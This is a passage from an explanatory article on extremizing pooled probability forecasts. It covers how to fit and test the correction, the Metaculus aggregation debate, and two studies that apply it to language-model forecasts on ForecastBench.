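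Peker and Wilkening tested the method on 910 tasks involving science statements, US state capitals, art prices and American football, and found that it improved calibration compared with several alternatives. The method assumes that evidence for and against an event is, on average, equally informative relative to the starting point. It also needs the second answer from each person, which most existing forecasting data lack.

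With enough past questions, a forecaster can fit the reference point along with the factor. Multiplying out the formula above gives

new log odds = a × pooled log odds + (1 − a) × reference log odds,

which is Platt scaling with an intercept. Dividing the fitted intercept by 1 − a gives the log odds of the reference point.

The fitted reference point can differ from the base rate. Powell and colleagues fitted this formula to forecasts about 500 general knowledge statements, half of them true. The average forecast was above 50% for about three-quarters of the statements, perhaps because the false ones were altered facts that still sounded plausible. The fitted slope was about 4 and the intercept was negative, which puts the reference point above the 50% base rate. The intercept corrected for a tendency to believe the statements, and it would probably make forecasts worse on questions where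 people did not have that tendency.

### Fitting and testing the factor

Fitting starts with a set of resolved questions similar to those the group will face next, with forecasts made equally far ahead. The analyst sorts the questions by date, fits the factor on the earlier ones and compares the corrected and uncorrected forecasts on the later ones. All the forecasts for one question should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the analyst could fit the factor using Monday's forecast and the question's outcome, then test it on Tuesday's forecast for the same question, which could make the correction look more accurate than it is.

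When data are scarce, cross-validation makes fuller use of them. Powell and colleagues divided 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project into ten parts and predicted each part with parameters fitted to the other nine, so that no factor was scored on the questions used to fit it. But unless the parts follow date order, some predictions rely on outcomes that nobody knew at the time, so the test may miss a change in the crowd or the questions.

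The fitted slope for the mean was about 3.4, and the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061. Without the intercept, that slope would move the five forecasters' combined forecast from 76% to 98%, which would be hard to justify for such a small group with no track record. The tournament questions drew about 500 forecasters each, and the mean was on the right side of 50% for 91% of them. Even there, moving every forecast to 0% or 100% would have scored worse than the correction, averaging 0.09, because the 9% of questions on the wrong side would each have scored 1.

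A short record leaves the factor very uncertain. For the five analysts with a hundred forecasts of 80%, the best-fitting factor was 1.6, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.1. If they had answered only 20 questions and 18 of the events had happened, the best fit would still be 1.6, but the interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.6, too wide to show whether to extremize at all. Related questions add less information than the same number of independent ones, because one surprise election result can decide ten of them at once.

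Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% need a cap before anyone can average log odds, and the cap can matter as much as the factor. Suppose the most confident of the five forecasters says 100% instead of 90%. If the cap is 99%, the mean of log odds gives 85.0%. When Powell and colleagues tested this pool, they moved every forecast a thousandth of the way toward 50%, which turns 100% into 99.95% and would give a pooled forecast of 91.2%. After extremizing with a factor of 1.53, the two versions give 93.4% and 97.3%. Whoever fits the factor should therefore choose the cap beforehand and keep it for later forecasts. The mean of the probabilities needs no cap in this case, and the change from 90% to 100% raises it only from 76% to 78%. A separate cap of 99% on the final forecast limits the damage from a confident mistake by holding the worst possible logarithmic score to 4.6.

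Each added parameter increases the risk of fitting noise. A factor alone is the safest choice for a small record, and an intercept is worth adding only if there are enough questions to show a consistent bias. Powell and colleagues had enough data to add a third parameter for skewness, which measures whether a minority of forecasts lies far to one side of the rest. In their data, such minorities tended to be well informed, and moving the pooled forecast toward them lowered the Brier score further, from 0.061 to 0.046. On the general knowledge statements, which had about 100 forecasts each, the score fell less, from 0.107 to 0.098. With only five forecasts, one unusual answer can create the same skewness as an informed minority.

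## Checking whether the correction will help

Extremizing a forecast from 95% to 99.7% nearly doubles the logarithmic penalty if the event does not happen, from 3.0 to 5.9. If the event happens, the penalty falls only from 0.051 to 0.003, so it takes about 60 events that happen to offset one that does not.

On this score, the correction helps only if more than 98.4% of the events that the group puts at 95% actually happen. The break-even point for the Brier score is lower, at 97.4%, and is always halfway between the old forecast and the new one. For the five analysts, doubling the log odds moves 80% to 94%, so the break-even point is 87%. Their record of 90% is above that, so the correction improves their Brier score.

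Very confident forecasts are hard to check because they rarely fail. Out of a hundred forecasts of 95%, about five would fail if the group were calibrated, and one or two would fail if the events happened 98.4% of the time, the break-even point for extremizing. The difference is so small that a few surprises can determine whether extremizing appears to help.

### When the pool should be less extreme

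If forecasters are overconfident and rely on the same source, their average needs an extremizing factor below 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* shows that even when forecasters are calibrated, their average sometimes needs to be moved back toward the base rate, and that this is more likely when they share evidence.

In the earlier loan example, two analysts started with background knowledge equivalent to one default in two loans, and each examined two more. Suppose the first sees two defaults and forecasts a 75% chance of default, while the second sees one default and one repayment and forecasts 50%. Their average forecast is 62.5%.

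| What the analysts examined | Different loans | Defaults among them | Right forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate loans | 4 | 3 | 67% |
| One defaulted loan in common | 3 | 2 | 60% |

If the analysts examined separate loans, the average needs extremizing. If both examined the same defaulted loan, the average counts that default twice and is too high. But if both had said 75% after seeing one loan in common, the average would still need extremizing, because they would have seen three defaults in three loans and the right forecast would be 80%. In general, though, the more evidence forecasters share, the more often the average should move back toward the base rate.

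An average can also be too extreme when the forecasters share no information except the base rate. In another of the paper's models, based on the normal curve, the base rate is 19% and two forecasters with separate evidence say 36% and 10%. Their average is 23%, but the right forecast is 21%, which is closer to the base rate. One forecast is above the base rate and the other is below it, and averaging the probabilities understates how much evidence it takes to move from 19% down to 10%.

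The paper then tested its methods on about a million home loans that the mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted, and on 73,000 used cars that the retailer Carvana bought, of which 12.3% were defective. Three machine learning models forecast each outcome. In both datasets, the best-fitting ensemble extremized the average of their forecasts about 80% of the time and made it less extreme the rest of the time.

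A correction can fail when it ignores the base rate. In the same data, adding Ranjan and Gneiting's beta transformation to the best weighted average worsened its logarithmic score from 0.2330 to 0.2359 for the loans and from 0.2932 to 0.2953 for the cars. A likely reason, as in the coup example, is that pushing forecasts away from 50% makes a loan with a 20% chance of default look safer, although it is more than twice as risky as the typical loan.

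### The dispute over Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people forecast public events. The forecast it shows users, called the Community Prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, explains that a forecast loses weight only as newer ones arrive, not as time passes.

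Metaculus also used to calculate a Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better track records and extremized the result. In the employee's analysis of up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions, it beat the Community Prediction in most comparisons. The margin could be tiny. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives it a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Neither comparison isolates the effect of extremizing, because the two forecasts also weight forecasters differently.

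Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and left it visible only in the Aggregation Explorer. Most visitors therefore see a median that hasn't been extremized, and anyone who wants to extremize it has to decide whether it still needs the correction.

Results for 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on the platform give a more direct comparison. The extremized versions use Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which is close to √3 for crowds of this size.

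| Pooled forecast | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, more weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Extremized from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Extremized from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Extremizing from 50% helped with either weighting, using a factor that came from theory and wasn't tuned to these questions. But giving more weight to recent forecasts helped about three times as much.

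The results for 36% are less trustworthy because that figure is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Using 36% instead of 50% also raises every corrected forecast. Yet on 847 Metaculus questions, a pooling rule that moves forecasts toward "no" also beat the mean of log odds, with a Brier score of 0.114 against 0.116. It is hard to see why shifts in opposite directions would both help.

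A larger factor, 2.5, did worse on the same 847 questions. It improved the Brier score of the recency-weighted mean of log odds from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened its logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386, because it greatly increased the penalties for the crowd's few confident mistakes.

The main objection to extremizing these forecasts is that the crowd has become less underconfident. By Metaculus's own measure, the community was about 22% underconfident before 2020 but only about 4% afterward. A factor that works well across the whole period may mostly be correcting forecasts from the early years. Unless a set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve it in hindsight, so that improvement is weak evidence that the factor will help on the next hundred questions. Metaculus forecasters can also see one another's forecasts, so they may have less private evidence for extremizing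 to recover.

Defenders of extremizing reply that a crowd's confidence probably changes slowly, so recent questions should be a reasonable guide to the next ones. Forecasters can test this without hindsight by fitting the factor to the last 100 resolved questions, applying it to new ones and refitting as more resolve. Over roughly 200 questions, this rolling method scored slightly better than both the median and the unextremized mean of log odds, but the three were almost indistinguishable. This result weakly supports a small correction, but it doesn't support applying a factor of √3 to the current crowd by default.

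### Two opposite results for language models

Two papers from Bridgewater AIA Labs, with one author in common, tested multiplying the log odds of language models' forecasts by √3, without fitting the slope. Both used ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. *AIA Forecaster* reported in November 2025 that the correction improved the forecasts, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reported a year later that it made them worse.

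| | *AIA Forecaster* | *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 |
| Questions | July 2024 | May to July 2026 |
| Forecast extremized | Average of ten runs | Single run |
| Brier score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

The scores in the two columns are not comparable because the questions differ and may not be equally difficult. An appendix to the later paper describes its forecasts as ensemble means, but 0.1517 is the score of single runs. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered the score to 0.1417, and none of the paper's baselines extremized that average. The paper's result is therefore evidence against extremizing single forecasts from this model, but it does not show how extremizing would have affected a pooled forecast.

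The later paper does not test whether the deterioration is larger than chance would produce. It used 243 questions from markets and 1,344 from datasets, but some of the dataset questions repeat the same question for different dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,344 independent questions would. A slope of √3 can also be too strong even when a milder one would help, so the result doesn't show whether the best slope for GPT-5.1 was above or below 1.

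For o3, *AIA Forecaster* compared the fixed slope with fitted ones. Fitting the slope on the same benchmark, leaving out the question being scored, gave 0.1071, barely better than the fixed slope's 0.1076. Fitting it on another research team's benchmark gave 0.1104, which kept a little over half of the fixed slope's gain. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that can fit any rising curve, scored 0.1097 when fitted on the same benchmark but lost most of its benefit when fitted on the other one, scoring 0.1134.

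The best slope, calculated after the outcomes were known, was 2.27 for the AIA system and 1.72 for the superforecasters who had answered the same benchmark. The AIA system with a slope of √3 still beat the superforecasters at their best slope. But in the Good Judgment Project, teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing, so a factor fitted to skilled people in one setting may not suit equally skilled people in another.

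### Hedging or lost information

A language model's average forecast can be too cautious because each run hedges, or because averaging loses evidence that only some runs found. *AIA Forecaster* attributes the caution to hedging and gives training on human feedback as the probable cause.

In one of its examples, o3 forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, which implied a weekly chance of about 0.13% that someone would break it. o3 allowed for extra risk around the Paris Olympics, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknowns. Cielo kept the record.

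Another example is less convincing evidence of hedging. The model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, when the index or similar ones had risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but only a long record of such forecasts could show that 60% was too cautious.

The scores give better evidence. Averaging lowers the Brier score by exactly D, the measure of disagreement in Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem. A randomly chosen o3 run scored 0.1199 and the average of ten scored 0.1140, so D was about 0.006. If the single runs had been calibrated, a disagreement this small would justify moving the average only about 5% to 7% further from the base rate, for any base rate between 30% and 70%. But the √3 slope that improved the score moves a 70% forecast to 81%, increasing its distance from 50% by 56%. Averaging alone cannot explain why so large a correction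 helped, so the individual runs must have been underconfident.

This fits how the system works, because the runs share a model, its training data and most of the easily found evidence, even though each run searches for news independently and can find different articles. The median of the ten runs also scored about as well as their mean, which suggests that random error was not pulling the mean far toward 50%.

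A typical GPT-5.1 run was about 10 percentage points from the average of the model's ten runs, compared with 8 points for o3. Extremizing a single run magnifies its random error as well as its evidence, which is one possible reason the correction failed.

The forecasts may also have been wrong in a way that extremizing could not fix. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* multiplied every probability by the same number below 1, and the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1498. That can happen only if the higher forecasts tended to be too high, and extremizing would have pushed those above 50% even higher. The model, questions, search tools and prompt all changed between the two papers, so we can't tell from their results which change mattered most.

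The later paper also gives a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the outcomes. It asked GPT-5.1 separately for the probability that each event would happen and the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but they typically missed by about 22 points. Extremizing increased the typical gap to 27 points, while averaging ten runs reduced it to 11. Extremizing away from 50% would not have created a gap if the two answers had added up to 100%. A large gap is a reason to average more runs before extremizing.

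### A short check before extremizing

The check uses pooled forecasts that the group made on recently resolved questions before it knew the answers. A calibration curve groups these forecasts into ranges, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and compares the average forecast in each range with the share of events that happened. If events happened more often than forecast in the high ranges and less often in the low ones, the pool was underconfident and extremizing may help. If events happened less often than forecast in every range, the forecasts were too high, and extremizing alone would make the highest ones worse.

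Results from a small group of questions can be misleading. If a calibrated pool gives each of 25 independent events an 80% chance, anywhere from 16 to 24 of them could easily happen.

The next check is to fit separate slopes to the older and most recent questions, to see whether the crowd has changed. If the older questions give a slope of 1.8 and the recent ones give 1.1, the crowd has probably become less cautious and the old factor is too strong. Forecasts from a new version of a language model should have their own record, because the previous version's slope may not apply.

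The last step is to apply the older slope to the recent questions and compare the corrected forecast's score with the uncorrected pool's on each question. Some questions are much harder than others, which makes both average scores uncertain, but subtracting one forecast's score from the other's on the same question largely cancels the difficulty. Both Bridgewater papers compare forecasts using these differences and resample them 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance could produce. Related questions should be resampled together.

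If the gain could easily be due to chance, it is better to keep the uncorrected pool. If the Brier score improves but the logarithmic score gets worse, as happened on Metaculus with a factor of 2.5, it is worth trying a smaller factor and testing it on questions that weren't used to choose it.
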